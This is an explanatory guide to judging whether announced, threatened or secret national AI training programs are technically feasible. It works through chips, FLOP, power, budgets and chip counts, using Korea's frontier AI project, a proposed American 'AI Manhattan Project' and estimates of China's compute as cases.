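# Judging whether an announced national AI training program is technically feasible

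## What a national AI training program needs, and what "feasible" means

A national AI training program is a government-led or largely government-funded effort to train a large AI model under the country's own control. South Korea announced one in October 2026. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a project that begins in 2027 and aims to produce a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The government would spend about 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. Participating companies would have to match the state's money with private funds.

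Could Korea do this by its target date, with the resources it has or can get? The same question comes up about many other countries. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, lists 185 government-backed projects as of June 2026. Just under a third of them develop or adapt a model, while most of the others build data centers, supercomputers or other infrastructure. To judge any of them, an analyst has to know what resources training a model requires and which of several possible promises the government has made.

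### What happens in a training run

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for turning input text into output. A training run starts with random parameters and adjusts them. In the first and usually longest phase, pretraining, the computers run a huge body of text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the real token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can produce fluent text and reproduce many facts, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions.

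Post-training then turns this raw model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers repeat the procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of recent models' skill in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. It also uses the computers differently, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts and less of it adjusting parameters.

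A consortium under SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator, recently trained a model called A.X K1 on roughly 10 trillion tokens. According to its CNAS entry, pretraining took about 73 days of a roughly four-month project, on a cluster of Nvidia H200 chips that grew from 1,024 to 1,536. That comes to between 75,000 and 112,000 chip-days. The new project's 10,000 chips would provide the same number of chip-days in 8 to 11 days, and each of them is much faster than an H200, though bigger clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns. So Korea will clearly be able to train a large model if the chips arrive, but it is uncertain how good that model would be.

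A program needs more compute than the pretraining run alone uses, because developers also run many small experiments beforehand, restart runs that fail, and may have to serve the finished model to users from the same chips.

### The inputs and their units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and it is the usual measure of how big a training run was. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives the Vera Rubin's speed as 35 quadrillion (3.5 × 10^16). To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Both speeds must refer to the same number format, because chips work faster on numbers stored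 with fewer digits. A speed as high as 35 quadrillion almost certainly refers to a very coarse four-bit format, while the H100 reaches about one quadrillion with 16-bit numbers. Dividing one figure by the other would make a Vera Rubin worth 35 H100s, which is far too many.

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. Utilization is the share of that speed a run achieves, and for large runs it is often around a third or somewhat higher. It is easy to confuse with the share of a site's chips that are in use, or with the share of their rated power they draw. A cluster can have 95 percent of its chips busy, draw 80 percent of its rated power and still run at 35 percent utilization.

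Memory and networks account for much of the gap. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed right beside the processor, holds the parameters and supplies them to the processor, which can't compute while it waits for data. HBM is often scarcer than the processors, but Korea is unusually well placed because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. The network matters because the chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the parameters, and a slow link delays them all. This is why 10,000 chips in one hall are more useful for training than the same number spread across ten cities. Training one model across distant data centers, called distributed training, is possible but harder.

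All this equipment needs electricity, cooling and a building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use. If the computers use 20 megawatts and the PUE is 1.25, the site needs 25 megawatts from the grid. Construction can take longer than buying chips. In August 2026, Korea broke ground on a national computing center in Haenam, in the country's southwest, planned to hold 15,000 AI chips, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. A groundbreaking is good evidence that a project has a site, but weak evidence of when it will be finished.

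The Korean figures for data and staff are more puzzling. The science ministry's budget proposal, which 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* described in September, sets aside 800 billion won for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data. A.X K1 had already used ten times that many tokens, so the purchase can only supplement text that the developers get elsewhere. The proposal gives 25 billion won to a program for frontier AI talent, about half a percent of what it gives to chips and data. The companies will presumably pay most of the salaries, but a training run still depends heavily on people who have managed one before, because they choose the model's design, notice when training goes wrong, and keep thousands of chips working together.

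The program can buy the rest, but suppliers set the prices and delivery dates. The 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 chips is about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. The total funding is less clear than the headline suggests. A one-for-one match of the state's 4.7 trillion won would bring the total to 9.4 trillion. But at a parliamentary hearing on October 23, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha spoke of 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

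The state's own share needs checking too. 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September that it would come from a new Future Response Fund. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reported that parliament approved the fund on December 2 but cut its spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. Much of the cut came from moving eleven programs, including marriage and childbirth grants, into other accounts, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026), so the AI project's funding may not have been cut. An analyst would still want to see the project's line in the final budget before counting the money.

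These inputs do not substitute for one another very well. A country with 10,000 chips but power for only 6,000 can run only 6,000 until it adds power. The binding constraint is the input that runs out first and so determines the program's size or date. Most of the work in a feasibility assessment is finding it.

### Four claims that announcements blur

For an assessment, a frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at the date in question, but official texts use "frontier" more loosely. In February 2026 the European Union opened a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model, which the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presented as a way to advance European AI. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026), a notice about the same competition from the Italian supercomputing center CINECA, mentions more than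 400 billion parameters and outperforming the best current systems. It also explains "frontier" as the ability to adapt to many domains with little modification. Size, performance and adaptability are three different tests. A.X K1 would pass the size test with 519 billion parameters, yet it was trained on a cluster of at most 1,536 chips. It uses only 33 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation required. A parameter count is therefore weak evidence of a model's rank or even its training compute.

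A government's most modest claim is that it will train some model at home. Many countries can do this. Most of those in the CNAS index take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it on local data for a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. CNAS also counted 21 projects that train models from scratch below the frontier, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Korea has already trained a model at home, A.X K1.

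Training a frontier model is far more demanding, and CNAS says only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital for it. Korea's project has "frontier" in its name, but its stated target is lower. In 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, told reporters it was unrealistic to aim at competing on equal terms with the richest American companies. Ryu thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and a corresponding private sum, Korea could aim to come close to China's top models. An analyst should judge the project against that target, not its name.

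A government may also mean that it will keep pace with the frontier. That requires continued spending, since chips age and rivals train new models. Korea's recent history shows how quickly a plan can fall behind. Its earlier national competition, launched in 2025, was to end with two finalists receiving 1,000 chips each throughout 2027. After Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, officials and companies concluded, by Ryu's account, that the race had entered a different phase. Ryu now says that support on the scale of 1,000 chips cannot keep a developer near the frontier. The new plan offers ten times as many, but a single purchase of chips, however large, can keep a developer there for only one or two generations of models.

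Finally, hardly any program could do all this without foreign suppliers, though a government may claim that its own will. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Korea's plan and its wider build-out both depend on Nvidia's chips. In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Nvidia had reaffirmed a plan to supply 260,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026). This dependence counts against the program's feasibility only if the government also promises independence, but it does mean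 that the program is feasible only as long as the supplier, and the government that regulates the supplier's exports, allow it.

Some announcements make none of these claims. In April 2026 the Government of Canada invited applications to build a supercomputing system for researchers, innovators and institutions (*Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). Assessing this as a plan to train a frontier model would test a promise the government had not made.

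### Feasible, intended, wise

A program is technically feasible if the state has a realistic way to bring all the inputs together by the stated date. Some plans are more realistic than others, so a useful answer is a probability, along with the assumptions behind it. The Korean project starts in 2027, but neither Nam's report nor Ryu's published answers include a date by which the model should match its Chinese rivals, so an analyst would have to supply one.

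Whether a program is feasible is a separate question from whether the government intends to carry it out, and motives bear on the second. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that access to the best models now depends on two American companies and the United States government, which temporarily banned one of those models, Fable 5. That is a good reason for Korea to want its own model, but it has no bearing on whether Korea can build one.

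Political will is whether the government will stick to the plan through budgets, delays and elections. Korea's record on this is mixed. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, reported that four days after Ryu's press conference, Bae told parliament that the project was still at the "ideation" stage. Its legal form was still undecided later in October. Such indecision does affect feasibility, because it uses up time. The ministry planned to call for applicants once the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Each month that schedule slips may delay the training run by a month or more.

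Whether the program is wise is also a separate question from whether it is feasible. Park worried that a company with 16 trillion won in capital would amount to a monopoly privilege for a favored group. Even if that worry is justified, the program could still be feasible.

### Announced, threatened and secret programs

Korea's project is an announced program, like Japan's FRONTia project or the European Union's planned AI gigafactories. The government has publicly announced some figures and a date, and the analyst asks whether the state can do what it says by then. To answer this, the analyst looks for the binding constraint, the one shortage that would make the program late or smaller than announced.

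A threatened program depends on what others do. Suppose a government declares that it will train its own frontier model if Washington cuts off access to American ones. The analyst has to estimate what the state will have in hand on the day of the cutoff and how long it would need from there. The United States might well withhold its chips too, in which case the program would have to run on hardware already in the country. A program that is feasible today could therefore be infeasible after a cutoff, which is the only time the government would carry it out.

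A suspected secret program comes with no public statement to test, so the analyst has to define the claim. The question is how large a training run the state could carry out with resources that outsiders cannot account for, and whether they would notice. Finding that such a run is possible is not evidence that one is under way. Suppose an analyst's 90% interval for a country's stock of chips (the range that the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number) runs from 40,000 to 60,000 H100e, and known projects use 40,000. A hidden program could then have anywhere from zero to about 20,000 H100e. The upper end of the interval deserves the most attention here, whereas for an announced program the lower end does, because the risk there is a shortfall. Secrecy also constrains a program, since the state cannot recruit openly or order from suppliers in its own name, and large sites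 are hard to conceal.

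## Turning an announcement into numbers that can be checked

The analyst starts by writing down a claim that could turn out to be false, whether the government has announced a program, threatened one or kept quiet. The claim should state what class of model the program will train, where and by when, and who will own and supply the chips. "Korea will build frontier AI" leaves out almost all of this. A better claim is "By December 2028, a Korean company will have trained a model on its own 10,000 Vera Rubin chips from Nvidia, at a single site in Korea, and the model will match the best Chinese open-weight model of that month."

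In that sentence, only the chips, their number and the Chinese rivals come from Korean officials. The owner, the date, the single site and the words "of that month" are guesses. If the government means today's Chinese models rather than those of that month, its task is much easier. The analyst should mark each guess as an assumption, because changing one can reverse the verdict.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on training runs and AI hardware, publishes good examples of checkable numbers for private data centers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers a site in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The entry lists the owner separately from the users, who include the rival developer Anthropic. It also names the chips and gives dated milestones, with computing capacity measured in H100 equivalents (H100e): land clearing in February 2025, 278,000 H100e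 in October 2025, 1.1 million in June 2026 and a forecast of 1.8 million for February 2027. Anyone with satellite pictures can test most of these milestones. For a government program, many of the same fields would be blank at first, and those blanks show what to look for next.

### From chips to FLOP, megawatts and money

The most important conversion gives the size of the training run:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

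Suppose a program has 100,000 H100s and trains for 100 days at 40 percent utilization. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying 100,000 by 9.9 × 10^14, 0.4 and 8.64 million gives about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so an 8-bit run of the same length would reach 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice the gain is often smaller, because developers keep some steps in 16 bits and a faster processor spends more time waiting for data. If utilization fell to 30 percent, the total would be 5.1 × 10^26. All three figures describe the same chips running for the same 100 days, so an analyst needs to know the precision used to interpret a FLOP total.

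*AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts chips into H100e using their 8-bit speeds, or their 16-bit speeds if they have no 8-bit mode. It counts "dense" speeds, which exclude the gain from skipping zeros that chipmakers often include in advertised speeds. If a Vera Rubin is half as fast in 8 bits as in 4, it is worth about 8.8 H100e, and Korea's 10,000 chips are worth about 88,000, roughly the size of the small case above.

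A program can also train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better model.

Power follows from the number of chips:

site power = chips × server power per chip × share of rated power drawn × PUE

A server with eight H100s has a rated power of about 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 100,000 chips need 127.5 megawatts at full load. Servers in training draw somewhat less on average. If they draw 77 percent of their rated power and the PUE is 1.2, the site uses about 118 megawatts. The grid connection must cover the site's peak demand, which is 153 megawatts at full load. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others, and a new government operator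 probably belongs with the others. The power calculation does not use compute utilization.

If the government has announced only a sum of money, the analyst divides:

chips = hardware budget ÷ price per chip

The difficulty is deciding what the price includes. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs about $3 million, which is $42,000 per chip, or about $16,500 per H100e. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100e. Its price per H100e is higher, at $32,000, because it covers the whole site. A billion dollars therefore buys about 60,000 H100e in racks but only about 31,000 in a working data center. Korea's 3.9 trillion won comes to about $33,000 per H100e, so it seems to cover a whole site, although the budget may simply be generous.

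When a government gives several figures, an analyst can use the formulas to check them against one another. If the money would pay for 100,000 chips but the site has power for only 30,000, either the plan has a gap or one of the figures refers to a later phase.

### What counts as the frontier, and when

An analyst can judge whether a planned training run would be large by comparing it with the largest known runs. The largest with a published compute estimate is the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but warns that this figure relies on vague company statements. Many other estimates are even less reliable. Epoch AI grades its estimates from high-precision to speculative, and it grades its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

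Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave the number of chips rather than the FLOP, but the formula can give a rough total. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, in racks of 72. If they are GB200s, each can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At 30 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Since the length, precision and utilization of the run are all unknown, a total from 4 × 10^26 (60 days in 16 bits) to 3 × 10^27 (180 days in 8 bits at higher utilization) seems possible.

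The same article shows why it helps to check units. The headline gives the number of chips used to train the model as 100,000, but the text refers to about 100,000 racks. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million chips and need about 13 gigawatts, while the largest AI data center in the world has about one. A hundred thousand chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, which is what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had from December 2025 until spring.

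The frontier also moves quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a government decides today to match a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and takes two years. If the trend holds, the largest runs will by then use about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, 25 times as much as the government's model. The 90% interval for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, gives a gap of 16 to 36 times. So the analyst should compare the program with the frontier expected on the delivery date.

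Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a conservative estimate of 10 and an aggressive estimate of 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A minister who promised a "10^26-class" model in early 2025 was promising one of the largest in the world, but by 2027 a model of that size may not rank in the top thirty.

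Continued from Grok 4, the trend would have put the largest run at about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026, the top of the range for Astra. The trend might not hold, because the record for computing power at a single site doubles only every seven months, and about a third of past growth came from longer runs, which cannot lengthen forever. But runs larger than Grok 4's may already be under way or finished. Willison (2026) quotes a May filing in which SpaceX reported that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Half a million H100e, about what the site had in April, could reach nearly 3 × 10^27 in 100 days.

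Compute is also only a rough guide to quality. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found better returns in post-training. A country with a tenth of the frontier's compute therefore might not produce a much worse model, particularly if it can learn from what others have published, but it would be unwise to plan on this.

### Reworking an estimate of an American "Manhattan Project"

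In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a program could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when the paper was published. The estimate assumes that the government would pool private companies' computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, which is now about $244 billion a year.

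One of the two methods used to estimate the training compute starts from three years of spending, with 80 percent going to hardware. The initial price is $45,000 per H100, or 2.2 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar, and performance per dollar is assumed to improve by 30 percent a year. This buys the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, with 8-bit precision doubling their speed, these chips would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

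The other way starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that the AI chips already in the United States were worth $99 billion, projected purchases of about $230 billion a year, and arrived at 27 million H100e. By their estimate, the resulting training run would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the assumptions from their money-based estimate, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, which is close to their headline figure. Estimates of this kind commonly differ by a factor of two or three.

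A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin in September, so chips that arrive later contribute little or nothing. If the three years of spending had started in July 2025, when the article appeared, about a third of the computing power would have come too late for the run. However, chips have been improving faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI now finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, which would raise the three-year total of computing power by about a fifth.

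The power estimate has a bigger problem, because Berg and Ho appear to have multiplied the power by the compute utilization. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming 10,200 watts for an eight-chip server, a PUE of 1.1, chips that become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and a "utilization of 0.4". Without the last two assumptions, the chips would need 38 gigawatts. Efficiency alone could bring this down to 7.4 only if the average chip were five times as efficient as an H100, which would take almost five years at 40 percent a year. If the power is also multiplied by 0.4, the average chip needs to be only about twice as efficient, which is reasonable for purchases between 2025 and 2027.

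That doesn't work, because a chip at 40 percent utilization draws far more than 40 percent of its rated power. Its memory and network links stay busy, and the processor uses electricity even when idle. For one of Google's chips, Epoch AI assumes a rated power 1.3 times the measured average, so the servers draw about 77 percent of their rated power on average. The table recalculates the requirement at that level and at full rated power. The last two rows start instead from the power per H100e at two real sites, with a PUE of 1.2. Colossus 2 uses 850 watts per H100e. For a site in Louisiana, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 5.2 million H100e on about 2.1 gigawatts by the end of 2029, or 394 watts each.

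| Basis of the estimate | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|
| As published | 7.4 GW |
| Servers draw 77% of rated power | 14 GW |
| Servers draw all of their rated power | 18.5 GW |
| Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 in 2026 | 28 GW |
| Chips as efficient as those expected at Hyperion in late 2029 | 13 GW |

Even with the chips expected in late 2029, the project would need nearly twice the published figure. A program built between 2025 and 2027 would probably need 15 to 25 gigawatts.

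This undermines part of Berg and Ho's argument that power would not be a bottleneck. They relied partly on American companies' existing plans to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, which would have covered 7.4 gigawatts but not 14. Using the first two corrected rows, 8.8 gigawatts would power 13 to 17 million H100e, enough for a training run of about 10^29 FLOP, half the headline figure.

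Building the whole project at one site, which Berg and Ho treated as the hardest case, now looks infeasible by 2027. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computers when completed in 2028. The five largest planned sites together come to 9.1 gigawatts, or about 11 with cooling. The project would therefore have to use distributed training. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber, and found that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. But it expects only 5 × 10^28 FLOP from those 10 gigawatts, a quarter of what Berg and Ho expected from 7.4. Most of the difference comes from how the two estimates treat utilization, and the rest from Epoch AI's higher PUE and more cautious assumptions about the chips.

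The main conclusion holds up better than the power figure. Berg and Ho argued that a national project could put the United States about two years ahead of the trend in training compute. Since the compute used in the largest runs doubles every 5.2 months, halving the project's run would shorten that lead by only about five months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by about ten. They also estimated that pooling existing resources, without any extra power, would make the largest run four to five times as big, which is about a year's growth. Such a project therefore still seems able to speed up scaling considerably, though by about a year to a year and a half rather than two.

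Berg and Ho acknowledged much of what they left out. They assumed ample money and political support and looked mainly at physical limits. If the project began because of a war over Taiwan, Nvidia might be unable to deliver the chips. So much extra demand could also raise prices, so that $244 billion would buy less. And developers can't go straight to a run hundreds of times larger than any before it, because they first need to do intermediate experiments and test runs, one after another. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

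Time is now the most serious of these objections. A project that began in December 2026 would have less than ten months before the run had to start, but a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. The project could meet the original date only by taking over sites that companies have already built, and even then it would have hardly any time for test runs.

### Common errors

Mixing precisions is a more common mistake than Berg and Ho's, and the result is not always as implausible as a Vera Rubin worth 35 H100s. For example, dividing a GB200 rack's 8-bit speed, 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, by the H100's 16-bit speed makes the rack worth 364 H100s instead of 182, which doubles every figure that depends on it.

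Multi-year budgets are easy to misread. The SpaceX filing that Willison quotes describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. A headline could truthfully call this a $45 billion deal, but it provides about $15 billion of computing a year, so someone who took the total for a yearly budget would overestimate the number of chips threefold. Either side can also cancel with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is under $4 billion. Government programs have similar limits, such as spending that depends on a later parliament. Conversely, Berg and Ho's $244 billion is a yearly figure, and a reader who took it for the whole cost would estimate only a third of the chips.

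Using a chip's peak speed instead of the speed it achieves inflates the result even more. Past training runs in Epoch AI's database achieved between 17 and 55 percent of peak speed, with GPT-4 at about 34 percent, so using the peak overstates the real total by a factor of roughly two to six. A government that announces a cluster's speed in "exaflops" (10^18 operations per second) is almost always giving the peak, often for low-precision arithmetic.

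The largest errors probably come from treating all of a company's or country's chips as one cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. About half of its computing that year went to serving users, and much of the rest to research and experiments. The 100,000 chips that trained Astra had about a seventh of the computing power of that stock. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A country's chips are even less like a single cluster, because they belong to many owners, are spread across many buildings and mostly have customers already. A government that wants them for one training run has to buy out those customers, requisition the chips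 or wait for them to become available.

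## Counting the chips a country has and can get

Before a government can buy out or requisition chips for a training run, both it and anyone judging its plans need to know how many the country has. Korea's chips are easy to count because an analyst mainly has to track orders and deliveries from one supplier, Nvidia. China's are much harder to count because they come from more than a dozen makers, smugglers bring in some of them, and Chinese companies rent others abroad.

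### Sales, sites and workloads

An analyst can estimate the number of chips sold by dividing each chipmaker's AI chip revenue by the average price, then convert the total into H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes an Epoch AI dataset that estimates shipments from the major chip designers in this way. Few companies design AI chips in large numbers and most publish their revenue, so the count misses few chips. But sales figures don't show where a chip ended up. *Data on AI Chip Owners* (Epoch AI, 2026) assigns the chips to the companies that own them, though most leading developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI has since used customs records to assign chips to countries. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

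Another way is to list data centers and add up their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 500 systems, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the researchers found them by running web searches, having a language model extract the name of every supercomputer in the results, and looking up each one by hand. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. But such a list shows where the chips are, who runs them and often how much power they have, which sales figures don't.

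Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from how they are used. They estimate how many questions users ask, how many videos users generate and how many models companies train, then calculate how many chips this work requires. This method can catch chips missing from sales reports, but it misses idle chips and those running secret workloads.

These methods can give answers that differ by a factor of ten. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND study of distributed training, puts the computing power operating in the United States at the start of 2026 at roughly 1.4 million H100e. Sales data suggest a much higher figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, and a 72 percent US share of that would be about 14 million.

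The RAND number can hardly include every chip in the country, because OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. It is probably a total for data centers that researchers could identify individually, since it is about a tenth of the sales figure, which is roughly the share such lists capture. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary cloud data centers that get no news coverage. Chips still in transit or waiting for power explain only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold, so even if every chip took three months to install, more than 11 million H100e would have been running in the United States.

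An analyst should therefore compare countries only with counts made in the same way. RAND counts 123,000 H100e in Europe and about 11 times as many in the United States. Dividing the 14 million from sales data by RAND's European figure would instead give a ratio of more than 100.

### China's chips from the supply side

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a pair of 2026 articles in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Aqib Zakaria counted chips and Nick Corvino counted workloads, and they compared numbers only after finishing. Zakaria's supply-side count adds up chips from four channels.

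| Channel | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports, simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Tenders, reports on single sites, simulation |
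| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

American export controls have determined which chips China could import legally. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. When the US restricted it, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, which were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. The US restricted those a year later, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, but they add only 224,000 H100e to the total.

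Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic channel, and nine smaller makers supply the rest. This estimate is firmer than the ones for smuggling and renting because it draws on company reports, although the chips may perform worse than their specifications.

Renting is the largest channel and the least certain. Chinese companies use data centers abroad, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and American controls generally permit this. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, gave each a range, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, because cloud companies don't publish how much their Chinese customers use.

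A feasibility assessment should list chips rented abroad separately. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs because data takes too long to travel to and from China. That delay would be a problem for a run split between Johor and Beijing, but a run that stays inside one building in Johor needs only occasional contact with China. The bigger risk is that the host country or the United States could end the rental. If a Chinese program is supposed to work after a complete cutoff, the assessment should therefore exclude these chips, which leaves about 1.8 million H100e in China.

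ChinaTalk apparently got its total range of 1.75 to 4.8 million by adding up the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. But all four channels are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. They may not be independent, since an analyst who underestimates how much smuggling goes undetected may make the same mistake about renting. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude, so the wider range may better reflect the uncertainty, even if the method behind it is wrong.

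### The cross-check from workloads

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. It begins with inference, the running of finished models for users, and estimates that China's inference needs the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. The largest item is business customers' use of models, at 50,000. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion, which implies at least 41,000 H100e for OpenAI's business customers. Corvino reached the 50,000 by adding guesses for other American companies and assuming that Chinese demand is 40 percent of the American total. He assigns another 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the estimate he is least confident in.

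Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time because demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve for peaks. If the chips are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e installed for inference.

For training, the estimate starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half, on the view that Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, and scaled it up to all the country's developers to get 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year and are busy 80 percent of that time, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. That makes a minimum of about 558,000 H100e installed. Dividing by 20 percent, the assumed share of all China's chips in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million H100e.

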